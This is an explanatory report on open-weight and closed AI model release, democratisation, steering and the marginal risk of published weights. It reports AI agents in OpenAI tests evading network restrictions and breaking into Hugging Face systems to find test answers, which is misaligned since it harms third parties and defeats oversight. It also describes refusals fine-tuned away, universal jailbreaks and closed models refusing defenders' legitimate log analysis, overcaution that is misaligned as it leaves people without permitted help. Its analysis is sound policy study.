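# Steering and Democratising Powerful AI: Open-Weight Models, Controlled Access and Safety

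## What do steering and democratising AI mean, and how are models released?

Steering AI means shaping what developers build and how it behaves, and correcting it afterwards. Here the term covers a whole society's ability to do this, not only a company's. Democratising AI means enabling more people to use it, develop it, benefit from it or govern it. Companies and commentators use the word in all four senses, often without saying which they mean. Many governments, companies and researchers want AI that is both steerable and democratic. Both aims depend heavily on how each developer decides who gets access to a finished model and on what terms.

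People disagree most sharply about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Closed models, by contrast, stay on the developer's computers, and customers use them through an app or a programming interface. The frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given time, is closed. Open-weight models let hospitals and universities use models they could never afford to train, but criminals can download them just as easily. The developer cannot take back a model once someone has downloaded it.

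### Weights, training and safeguards

A current AI model is a large network of simple processing units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit influences the next. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a training program sets these numbers by showing the model billions or trillions of examples and adjusting the weights when the model gets something wrong. This stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. The resulting weights are computer files that cost little to copy, so anyone who receives them gets the product of the whole training run without paying for it.

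Developers then train the model further, which is called fine-tuning. They might feed it a large collection of radiological images to make it better at reading scans, or reward the answers that people prefer and penalise the rest. Fine-tuning needs far less data and computing power than pre-training, and anyone who holds the weights can do it. In a related technique called distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. This works even when the stronger model is closed, and some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples.

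Safeguards against misuse can be part of a model's weights or part of the service the developer builds around it. Training a model to refuse certain requests changes the weights themselves, while input and output filters, usage monitoring and account bans belong to the service. ChatGPT, for example, is a service with a chat window, web access and content checks, and GPT-5 is one of the models that has powered it. Someone who downloads a model's weights gets the model without the developer's filters and monitoring, and can fine-tune the refusals away. The "marginal risk" of a release, meaning the danger this adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible, is disputed.

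### Open-weight and open-source models

Journalists and companies often call any downloadable model "open-source". *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) points out that this usage covers both models whose developers release the weights publicly but keep other parts private, and models whose developers publish everything, including the training data.

The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has also written a demanding definition of open-source AI. Under version 1.0, people must be free to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must also supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers may withhold data they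 cannot share, provided they describe where it came from and how they selected and processed it.

Weights alone do not meet that definition, so most models that people call open-source are more accurately called open-weight. Meta's Llama models are a well-known example. Their licences restrict what users may do, and Meta publishes the code for running them but not for training them. Anyone with the weights can run and alter a model, and a researcher who also has the data and training code can trace a behaviour back to its source or repeat the training with something changed. The weights matter most for misuse because they are all a person needs to use the model.

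### From internal use to downloadable weights

A developer has several options between keeping a model secret and publishing it in full. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places them on a scale by how much control the developer gives up. The table below follows that scale, with one row for vetted partners, and shows what the developer keeps in each case.

| Release option | What the developer can see | What it can change | What it can withdraw |
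|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | All use, by its own staff | Everything | Everything |
| Vetted partners, on the developer's servers | Each partner's queries | Model, filters and rules | Any partner's access |
| Public app | Users' conversations | Model, filters and rules | Accounts, features or the whole service |
| Programming interface | Queries from customers' software | Model, rules and limits on volume | Any customer's access, or a particular capability |
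| Downloadable weights | Almost nothing | Future versions only | Nothing already downloaded |
| Weights, data and training code | Almost nothing | Future versions only | Nothing already downloaded |

Vetting users gives a developer less control when they download a model's weights than when they use the model on the developer's servers. In 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to academic researchers and others, case by case, to prevent misuse. Someone leaked the weights a week later, as Seger, Ovadya and colleagues recount in *Democratising AI* (2023), and they have circulated on file-sharing networks ever since. If Meta had given the same researchers accounts on its own servers instead, it could have closed an account that someone abused. People also share passwords and screens, but a developer can change a shared password to stop it from working.

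*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) makes the case for keeping weights on a server. A model is both information that people can copy and a tool that people can use, and a server lets the developer offer the tool without giving away the information. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. An early example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI opened to approved customers in 2020. OpenAI considered some uses generally safe, such as extracting keywords, banned others, such as spam, and judged the rest case by case, such as writing social media posts. It could watch for violations, block the customers responsible and rewrite the rules as it learned. Such control, which this report calls controlled access when the users are chosen or monitored, still has gaps. Customers can use a model's answers for distillation, and outsiders worked out the sizes of the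 GPT-3 models just by querying them.

Once the weights are public, the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete a dangerous model, which deters casual users but does little to stop a determined person who has already saved a copy. Developers have also tried withholding a small but necessary part of a model. Researchers at Microsoft, worried that their chatbot DialoGPT produced offensive text, published the model without the last piece of code that turned its output into words. Users either got nothing from it or found a substitute for the missing code online and had a complete, working model. Shevlane concludes from this that a developer cannot disclose enough to allow the good uses without also allowing the bad ones.

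Solaiman's scale also includes staged release, though this is a schedule rather than a level of access. The developer widens access in steps and uses the time between them to look for misuse and study possible harms. There is no agreed length for these intervals, but Solaiman estimates that serious research on social effects takes at least weeks, and sometimes years.

Releasing a model publicly does not make it accessible to everyone. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculated the cost of buying the hardware to run two of the best open-weight models in early 2025. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needed at least eight chips at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before the cost of servers. DeepSeek v3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, needed about $256,000 worth of chips. Renting computers or paying a hosting company is much cheaper for light use, and small distilled models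 could already run on a personal computer. Still, for someone without technical skills, a free chatbot built on a closed model was more accessible.

### How release choices have changed

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that promised to publish its research and share any patents. In 2019 it held back the largest version of its language model GPT-2 and released four sizes over nine months, while it and outside partners studied the possible harms. Solaiman's survey of releases from 2018 to 2022 shows that developers restricted language models more often from then on, and that larger models, especially from big companies, tended to stay closed. Meta, by contrast, let anyone download later Llama models under its licence. In January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which performed comparably to OpenAI's o1 on several tests. By August 2025 a model from Alibaba's Qwen family was the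 top open-weight entry on Chatbot Arena, a widely used ranking, according to Bengio and colleagues. That month OpenAI released its first open-weight models since GPT-2. Chinese developers have mostly led in open-weight models since then, but remain some months behind the frontier.

### Four meanings of democratisation

DeepSeek, Meta and OpenAI could each say they were democratising AI and mean something different by it. Seger and colleagues distinguish four meanings of the term.

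Democratising *use* means making AI easier for many people to use, through lower prices, simpler interfaces and, in some regions, better internet access. The authors do not think this is always desirable. For example, few people outside pharmaceutical research would gain much from using a drug-discovery system, and a malicious user could use it to find new toxins. Its benefits could still be shared widely if a small group of approved researchers ran it and the resulting medicines went to everyone who needs them.

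Democratising *development* means helping more people design and adapt AI. Published weights help, but so do training courses, cheap computing and tools that need no programming. Building a model this way can take a lot of organisation. More than a thousand volunteers built the language model BLOOM, which worked in 46 languages, over a year, with coordination from Hugging Face and money from the French government. Supporters expect a wider group of developers to serve needs that a few American companies overlook, and to find more flaws.

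The third meaning is about sharing *profits*. Taxes and a universal basic income are the familiar ways to do this. Under a more unusual proposal, the Windfall Clause, AI companies would bind themselves in advance to give away part of their profits if those profits ever exceeded a large share of the world's economic output, such as one per cent. Seger's shorter account, *What Do We Mean When We Talk About “AI Democratisation”?*, broadens this meaning to the benefits of AI in general, although it still mostly discusses money.

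Democratising *governance* means spreading influence over decisions about the other three. It might work through legislation, international bodies or citizens' assemblies, and it can lead to less access as well as more, just as democracies set speed limits and require prescriptions for some medicines. Seger and colleagues therefore give governance precedence. In their view, wider use, development or profit-sharing is good only so far as it fits the interests and values of the people it affects. They also call "AI democratisation" a mostly unfortunate term, and suggest saying "broad accessibility" when that is all the speaker means.

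Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from written descriptions, shows how these meanings can diverge. In 2022 its developer, Stability AI, first gave people access to the model on the company's own servers. It planned to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them twelve days after that access began. Stability AI then made them officially available to download.

The hosted version of Stable Diffusion already let more people use the model, but it did much less to help them develop it, because they could type requests but could not inspect or retrain the model. Once the model could be downloaded, people could run it on ordinary graphics cards, adapt it and build products on it, which also gave them a chance at some of the profits. They also did things with it that Stability AI had not planned. For example, Google researchers published a method for cloning a visual style but withheld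 the code for fear of misuse. One person reproduced the method on Stable Diffusion in eleven days and published the result.

The download did worst on governance. Emad Mostaque, then Stability AI's chief executive, presented it as a way to keep the technology away from "a centralised, unelected entity". Seger finds this ironic, because a single company had decided for everyone that a model able to make fake and damaging pictures of real people should be free to all. In Shevlane's terms, each person who downloads a model gains the freedom to use it as they like, but no power over how others use it. A woman who finds a faked picture of herself online is no better off for being able to download the program that made it.

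The hosted version was hardly democratic either, because the same company wrote the rules. Its advantage was that someone could still change them, including a legislature or regulator acting for the public. But giving governance precedence has a weakness, because the people a model affects live all over the world and no institution lets them decide together. National laws stop at the border. Until something better exists, keeping a model closed will usually leave its developer in charge.

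### What steering requires

A model can follow its owner's wishes exactly and still be out of society's control. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct alignment, where an AI system accomplishes its operator's goals, from social alignment, which also covers the system's effects on everyone else. A program that writes convincing scam letters for a fraudster is directly aligned but not socially aligned. Steering, as a property of a society, is about social alignment.

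Steering AI requires someone who can correct a system. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) sets a demanding standard for this. Identifiable people must be able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision behind it and stop or limit the system while that can still change the outcome, and they must answer for it if they fail to act. The technical part of this can fail. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. Engineers noticed some of the traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July.

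A perfectly obedient AI model gives its full abilities to whoever controls it, whether their intentions are good or bad. Microsoft's AI division published draft rules in September 2026 under which its models must never resist correction or shutdown, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a similar rule. Rosenbacke and colleagues think this is the right rule for the machine, but it leaves open who has the power to correct or shut it down and who decides to use that power. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how a company that keeps its strongest models for internal use might acquire advanced cyberweapons and intelligence analysis of the kind normally found in states, without the democratic checks that states face. A coup has traditionally needed many people to cooperate, and any of them could refuse. If highly advanced AI did those people's work, a small group might stage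 one without them.

So the person who can correct a system also needs to be checked, and the current checks are weak. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) observes that a few people at each company make most of the important design choices. In *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about online content, assessed the document Anthropic calls Claude's constitution. It found the company's aspirations sincere but found little about how anyone could hold Anthropic to them. Letting voters make more decisions directly would not automatically fix this. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) calls for stronger human influence over AI's course, but doubts that a direct democracy would necessarily serve its citizens better in the long run.

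Publishing a model's weights removes one reason for needing a check on the developer, because it cannot abuse control over copies it does not hold. But it also means that nobody can correct all those copies. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that when a decision is irreversible, meaningful control exists only if someone can prevent or limit it beforehand. For an open-weight model, that means before the weights are published. A closed model can be corrected for as long as the developer runs it. Whether it is corrected depends mostly on the developer, because outside evaluators can examine the model and give warnings but have no authority to stop it.

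## Why spread powerful AI widely?

A company that keeps its model closed can change it, set its price and refuse people access. Many supporters of diffusion (the spread of AI capability to more people, firms and countries) think this is too much power for a few companies or governments to hold. Others want privacy, lower prices, independent research or better defences against attack. Open-weight models help with all of these to some extent, but the people who benefit most are those with the hardware and skill to run them.

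### Preventing concentrated power

States currently need their citizens to run an economy and an army, so citizens can bargain for freedoms, and companies have to pay well for skilled staff. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do everything a human worker can, would leave powerful actors with little reason to invest in ordinary people. Drago and Laine compare this to countries rich in natural resources, whose governments can neglect their citizens because government revenue does not come from taxing citizens' work.

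Their remedy has three parts: avert, diffuse and democratise. Averting means building defences against AI-assisted catastrophes, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and using AI to rewrite insecure software. It comes first because the authors expect governments to take control of AI after a serious disaster. Diffusing means spreading AI that keeps people economically useful. Democratising means tying institutions more closely to the public, through measures such as campaign finance reform and faster courts and legislatures. This is needed because people may still eventually lose much of their bargaining power.

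Some people who fear an AI catastrophe want to put all advanced AI under one national or international authority. Drago and Laine think this would cause the outcome they most want to avoid, because whoever controlled AGI would also control most of the economy. They do not trust such an authority to give up its power later. Their example is the Soviet Union, where a supposedly temporary dictatorship of the proletariat gave Stalin a stronger state that had no reason to fade away.

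Open weights are a fairly small part of what *The Intelligence Curse* means by diffusion. It also calls for tools that make workers more productive instead of replacing them, easy fine-tuning for small businesses, and eventually an AI chip in every home. In the longer run, each person might have an AI agent that works on their behalf and earns them an income.

This depends on people staying useful long enough to acquire a share of the AI economy. In April 2025, Drago and Laine estimated that, if the trend at the time continued, AI would need almost seven years before it could complete month-long software tasks 80% of the time. They thought breakthroughs would very likely shorten this, but still expected people to have at least a few years. A personal agent also won't earn much if companies can afford better ones and those win nearly all the business. Drago and Laine acknowledge this problem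 and know of no general argument that settles it.

### Vitalik Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, had reached a similar position two years earlier in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He observes that even despotic empires left people some freedom because their rulers could not pay attention to everyone, a limit that AI could remove. OpenAI was then serving over a hundred million customers with about 500 employees, and Buterin fears that similar technology would let a political elite of 500, or even a five-person board, control a whole country. He complains that too many plans for saving the world involve "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power".

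Buterin's alternative is "d/acc", where the "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential, and "acc" for acceleration. It means speeding up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to harm them, so long as they do not hand more power to a central authority. Examples include air filtering, open-source vaccines and secure software. Buterin thinks that defence and democracy support each other. Where attack is easy, people are more likely to accept a strong protector, who may never give the power back. Switzerland can leave much of its power to its cantons partly because its mountains make it hard to invade.

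In a sequel, *d/acc* (2025), Buterin explains why he wants to combine all the parts. If people decentralise technology without favouring defence, they might avoid a dictatorship but would live under a constant threat of catastrophe. If they build defences under central control, those in control may cause the disaster. Slowing technology down everywhere would delay its benefits and reward whoever secretly carried on.

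The criticism he found most compelling came from AI safety researchers, who pointed out that defences might take decades to build while AGI might be three years away. He proposed two stopgaps, starting with legal liability for harm. This could extend to the owners of any equipment an AI takes over, giving them a reason to secure it. If liability proved too weak, he would support being able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two in an emergency. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three major international bodies all signed an approval each week. This is a remarkably centralised measure for someone who favours decentralisation, although it would stop everyone equally.

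Buterin also doubts that many competing AIs would stay in balance. The share of the Ethereum network running the most popular program fell from over 70% to under 45%, but only because people worked to reduce it, and an AI that could improve itself might gain a permanent lead. So d/acc does not support publishing every model, because a model that helped attackers more than defenders would fail its test however many people had a copy.

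### Privacy and independence from suppliers

Anyone who uses a closed model has to send their questions and documents to an outside company. In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (2026), Buterin worries that people are starting to see "feeding your entire life to cloud-based AI" as normal. He would rather run models and keep files on his own machine, with every program isolated from the rest. But people who run their own AI must also protect it. Buterin cites security researchers who found malicious instructions in roughly 15% of the "skills", or add-ons, they had seen.

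A supplier can also cut its customers off. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that countries relying on American AI could lose it whenever Washington chooses, as many did in June 2026 when a US order led Anthropic to withdraw its two strongest models. In Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control*, the policy writer Dean Ball says foreign governments had already told him they feared that an American president, angry with Brazil for example, might turn off public services that run on American models. Ball calls open weights "the insurance policy", because nobody can switch off a copy that someone else holds. Mozilla.ai's *Sovereign AI* recommends that even firms that normally use a closed model keep an open-weight one ready as a fallback.

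This insurance covers the model a country already has, but not future ones. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, and Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) notes that the Chinese government has helped their development but may not always do so. A country that switches from American to Chinese models could come to rely on Beijing for improvements. Still, a model that slowly goes out of date is a much smaller problem than a service that stops overnight.

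### Price and competition

Drago and Laine imagine an AI system that can mostly do a skilled job and costs $20,000 a year. An employer could easily afford it as a replacement for a worker, but most workers could not afford it for themselves. Drago and Laine expect open-weight models to stop such prices from lasting long, because any company with the hardware can run the same model and sell access to it, so these companies have to compete on price.

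Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) calculates that the lowest price for a model about as good as GPT-4 fell roughly 60-fold over 45 months. Business Standard (2026) reports that Mozilla credits much of the fall to open releases, because Meta's Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek cut prices sharply in 2024 and the rest of the market had to respond. Better chips and more efficient models would have lowered prices anyway, so it is hard to say how much of the fall is due to openness.

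It is less clear who will keep paying to build these models. In July 2026 Mozilla estimated that open models handled about a third of AI use but earned only 4% of the revenue. In August DeepSeek began charging 2.3 to 4.6 times as much for the text its models produce. Its customers could at least look for another host with the same weights, which customers of a closed model cannot do. The cost of training is a harder problem. Big technology companies sometimes give software away to help sell their other products, but Nathan Lambert, who interviewed Ball and builds open models at the research institute AI2, doubts that any company will do this with something that costs a trillion dollars to make.

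### Research outside the AI companies

The Stimson Center also argues that openness makes AI safer, because a large and varied group of developers may spot faults that one company's staff would miss. Some research is difficult or impossible without the weights, such as examining what happens inside the network as it produces an answer, or retraining the model to see how its behaviour changes.

A downloaded model also stays the same, so another team can repeat an experiment on it, whereas a company can change a hosted model without telling anyone. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, if a request looked like an attempt at distillation, the service passed it to an older model without informing the user, so a researcher could have unknowingly studied the wrong model. AI researchers protested, and Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible two days after the release.

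Outside researchers mostly study weaker models, and some dangers may appear only in stronger ones. Lambert calls AI2's models "the foundation of research" but says they are falling behind the frontier. Researchers can also learn little from a model's weights about where a behaviour came from. Mozilla checked 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full description of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Closed developers could give outsiders deeper access under supervision, but the developers would then choose which critics got access.

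### Defence and the Hugging Face breach

When Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, the closed models it first turned to would not help. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an autonomous AI agent used a malicious dataset to run its own code on one of the company's machines, then stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face discovered the attack through its monitoring system, which uses AI to separate real alarms from daily noise.

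The investigators first tried to analyse the log of more than 17,000 events with frontier models from commercial providers. But the log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. So Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers. The team used it to reconstruct the timeline, identify the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days, and none of the credentials in the log left Hugging Face's systems.

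Hugging Face published this account on 16 July without knowing which model had attacked it. Five days later, OpenAI confirmed that its own models were responsible (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). They were GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), the models were looking for the answers to tests OpenAI was giving them.

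The episode shows that safeguards can hinder defenders when they most need help, but it does not prove that only open weights could have helped. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face has since joined OpenAI's trusted-access programme for cyber defence. Earlier membership might have prevented the refusals, but using a hosted model would still have meant sending the stolen credentials to an outside company, possibly the one whose models had stolen them.

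Hugging Face says that the incident "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advises other defenders to prepare for an emergency by choosing and testing a capable model that they can run themselves. This is sensible for organisations with the computers and staff to do it. But attackers can do the same, so one successful investigation cannot show whether open weights help defenders more than attackers overall.

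### Who can run and train a large model

GLM-5.2 is free to download but hard to run. It has 753 billion weights, according to Goniomma's *GLM-5.2 passes the frontier vibe check* (2026). It uses only about 40 billion for each token, or small piece of text, which saves computation, but the computer normally has to keep all of them in memory. At one byte per weight, they take up 753 gigabytes, nearly filling ten 80-gigabyte data-centre chips. At the early 2025 price of about $25,000 each, the chips alone would cost about $250,000.

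Serving many users costs far more. Lambert guessed offhand that it would cost $100,000 a day for a two-trillion-parameter model. He also thinks weights matter less than they used to, because a product like Claude depends on the tools and software around the model, and few outsiders know how to build those well.

Large providers also keep their chips busy by pooling requests from many customers, while a hospital running its own copy of a model pays for chips that may sit idle at night. People who use a hosting company instead give up some of the privacy that made the model attractive, but they can still change hosts if the price rises or the service stops.

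Smaller models spread more easily. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on their phone, without a signal. A broadcaster in New Zealand has built speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Such models give more control to people whom the big companies had little reason to serve. They do not give anyone access to frontier AI, because the best models that fit on a single chip are considerably weaker.

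Almost no one can train a leading model. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites estimates that the United States hosts 75% of the world's computing capacity and developed 59 significant models in 2025, compared with 35 in China and one each in France and Britain. A critic of Buterin, in *reply to vitalik on d acc* (2025), argues that much supposedly open technology combines centralised production with decentralised consumption. Small groups can buy and use solar panels, for example, but only a large group can manufacture them. Open-weight models fit this description fairly well. A downloaded model keeps working even if its developer changes its mind about releasing it, just as a solar panel keeps producing electricity if the factory closes. But the developer still decides what the next model can do and whether to publish it.

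### Who uses open-weight models

Software developers use open models widely. In May 2026, Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79% of them used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. Among those using open models, 51% had put one into a working product, compared with 63% among those using closed models.

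Computing and infrastructure costs were the most common difficulty with open models, but only 27% of developers named them, while 26% named security, privacy or compliance. More money also does not seem to solve the problem. Large companies were much more likely than small ones to have closed models in production (73% against 54%), but only slightly more likely to have open ones (57% against 53%). SlashData attributes this to the work of deploying and maintaining open models, which closed providers do for their customers. The hardware limit therefore matters most for the largest models, and even companies that can afford the chips often struggle with deployment and maintenance.

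Traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models, shows a similar pattern. In August 2026, eight of its ten most-used models by volume of text were open-weight, and seven of those were Chinese. But OpenRouter's customers like to compare models, and the figures leave out everyone who uses ChatGPT or Gemini directly. Even the overall open-weight share is uncertain. Mozilla's summary gives about a third, while Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, which draws on the same Mozilla report, gives 20%.

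*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that the top 100 developers accounted for over 90% of model downloads from Hugging Face before late 2022. Influence then spread to a wider group. But according to Hugging Face (2026), large organisations, mostly American and Chinese, still make the most popular models, and most of the new models that attracted attention in 2025 were either Chinese or adapted from a Chinese model. Thousands of people can adapt a model like Qwen, but they all start from what Alibaba chose to publish.

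## What risks does publishing a model's weights add?

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses most of its ability to notice misuse and nearly all of its ability to stop it. The added danger is harder to establish, because criminals already have search engines, hacking tools and some access to closed models. A release adds little risk if it only enables what they can already do. But the small risks from many releases can add up to a large one, and nobody can undo a release.

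### Protections that end at publication

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer needs control over access to monitor use, apply filters, ban users, update safeguards or withdraw the model, and that it gives up this control permanently when it releases the weights. A little monitoring is still possible because companies that host open models for other people know which models they are running, as Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, so a developer could ask them to watch for misuse. But someone who wants to avoid attention can run the model on their own computers.

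A downloaded model keeps its trained refusals at first, but further training can remove them without making it much less capable. OpenAI did this to its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, in 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the altered model refused almost no unsafe requests and could still match the original on general tests. People had already published "uncensored" versions of many other open models, so a criminal may not have to do this training. Developers are trying to make refusals harder to remove, but so far determined people have managed to remove them.

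Because every saved copy keeps working, a developer also has to guess what people might do with the model years later. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that comparing the model with others on release day is not enough, since later fine-tuning can weaken its protections further. Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers may also be able to study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, and that a model's flaws carry over into products built with it.

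A permanent copy of a model might become less dangerous as defences improve. Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the forecast *AI 2027*, makes this argument in an exchange quoted in the forum post *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*. He thinks that if a minor lab published a dangerous model in 2028, far stronger closed systems would probably discover any terrorists who used it. The post's author replies that this would require worldwide surveillance of AI users within about two years, and that models are starting to be useful for biological weapons before any such defensive systems exist. Kokotajlo's argument seems stronger for hacking than for biology. Software companies fix old bugs, so a hacking model becomes less useful with age, but a known pathogen stays dangerous until there is a good vaccine or treatment.

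### SaferAI's tests of GLM-5.2

In 2026, the safety non-profit SaferAI tested the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and on "dual-use" biology, which can serve either medicine or weapons. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it. SaferAI also found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in ability at these tasks. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos said, "The frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk." A model that complies with dangerous requests may be more dangerous than a slightly more capable one that refuses them.

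The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had more mixed findings on the same model. GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop attacks on software, and they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards of the American models CAISI tested for comparison. But GLM-5.2 seemed harder to trick with clever prompts than other Chinese open-weight models. CAISI adds that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, even if the safeguards resist such prompts well.

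This makes it less clear how much GLM-5.2's lack of refusals matters. A skilled attacker could have removed any refusals anyway. Refusals would mainly have stopped people without the skill or motivation to remove them, and Bengio and colleagues think many users lack one or the other. They would also have hindered some defenders, such as Hugging Face, which turned to GLM-5.2 in July because closed models refused to read the log of an attack on its systems.

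Safeguards on closed models fail too. When Far.ai, another non-profit, tested Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google and Grok 4.5 from xAI, it discovered hundreds of "universal jailbreaks", which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. xAI and Google can at least patch their models for everyone at once, whereas Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.2, can do this only for customers of its own hosted service.

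### Attackers who can't be watched

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe worries less about losing a model's refusals than about losing the company's records of how attackers use it. Saxe argues that until June 2026, attackers who wanted the best AI had to use it on a company's servers. Even if they opened fake accounts and talked the model into helping, the company logged what they did. If it later discovered them, defenders could learn their methods, goals and targets. Saxe thinks this risk limited how much attackers used AI agents, which can carry out long tasks without supervision.

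GLM-5.2 removed that risk for criminals, because it was the first open-weight model that many people considered good enough for such tasks. Saxe calculates that a gang could run it on eight data-centre chips in a warehouse without anyone monitoring them. He expects criminals to start selling access to models like this, as they already sell malware and stolen passwords.

Saxe does not say how many attackers logging had deterred, and counting them would be very hard. Logging clearly did not stop everyone, since Anthropic has described criminals and spies using its Claude models. But Anthropic could investigate those cases only because it could see what its customers did, which supports part of Saxe's argument. A commenter on Saxe's post was surprised that DeepSeek's powerful V4 models had not caught on with criminals, and guessed that big models were still hard to run and that using a hosting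 company was risky because it might be watching. If so, the need for hardware and skill will protect people for a while, though less so as smaller models improve.

Saxe thinks attackers will inevitably automate much of their work, so he wants to focus less on denying them the best AI and more on getting defenders to adopt AI faster. He would give defenders the strongest closed models even if some attackers also got access. He argues that an attacker using a closed model that its developer monitors is less dangerous than one using a slightly weaker model in secret.

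### How to estimate marginal risk

Saxe compares open-weight models with closed ones. Kapoor and colleagues measure marginal risk against both closed models and existing technologies such as web search, because attackers can use those too. Their definition covers only intentional misuse, so accidents and AI systems that escape human control need a separate assessment.

To estimate marginal risk, an analyst has to specify a threat, including who might carry it out and how. The analyst then asks how large the risk already is, what defences exist, what evidence there is that an open model adds to the risk, and how easily people could defend against the added risk. Kapoor and colleagues looked at research on seven kinds of misuse, including scams, disinformation and biological weapons, and found that most of it did not clearly assess marginal risk. This helps explain why people disagree so much.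 One researcher may show that a model will give out dangerous information while another shows that the information is already online, and both may be right.

Suppose someone with no laboratory training wants to make a known pathogen. They can already read scientific papers and search the web, and they might trick a closed model into helping. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. Other defences work whether a model is open or closed. Bengio and colleagues list screening DNA orders, checking customers, detecting outbreaks early and stockpiling medicines.

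An open-weight model might add patient, unmonitored help when something goes wrong in the laboratory. The best evidence would come from uplift studies, which compare what people can do with and without a model. Much of the available evidence comes instead from written tests. These measure how well a model answers questions, but a person can understand an answer and still lack the manual skill to use it. Governments could tighten screening as a defence, but this takes time, and Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology. The added risk is therefore very uncertain, but even a small increase in the chance of a pandemic would be serious.

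Ransomware gangs already buy malware and stolen access from other criminals. A hospital can protect its network from them by requiring a second proof of identity at login, dividing the network so that an intruder cannot move freely, and keeping backups offline. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of using open models to find software flaws to be low, partly because earlier tools for finding flaws had also helped defenders.

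The evidence that open models add risk has since become stronger. The security firms Graphistry and Semgrep found that GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at investigating incidents and finding vulnerabilities, as Axios reported in *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). AISI tested the model on a simulated company network where a full attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. The network had no active defenders, so a real one could be harder to attack. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that the model did better on limited technical tasks than on long attack scenarios or open-ended research. This suggests that GLM-5.2 would be more useful for helping a gang that already has some skill than for replacing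 one.

Closed models could already do all of this, but GLM-5.2 still adds risk if those models would refuse to help with an attack, or if their developers would catch the gang. In that case, GLM-5.2 mainly gives the gang the chance to use an existing ability freely.

It is also unclear how easily hospitals could defend themselves. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Papadatos calls this overstated, because hospitals can't change their tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. Both could be right about different defenders, since a company like Hugging Face has engineers who can start using a new model in an emergency, while many hospitals don't.

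### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

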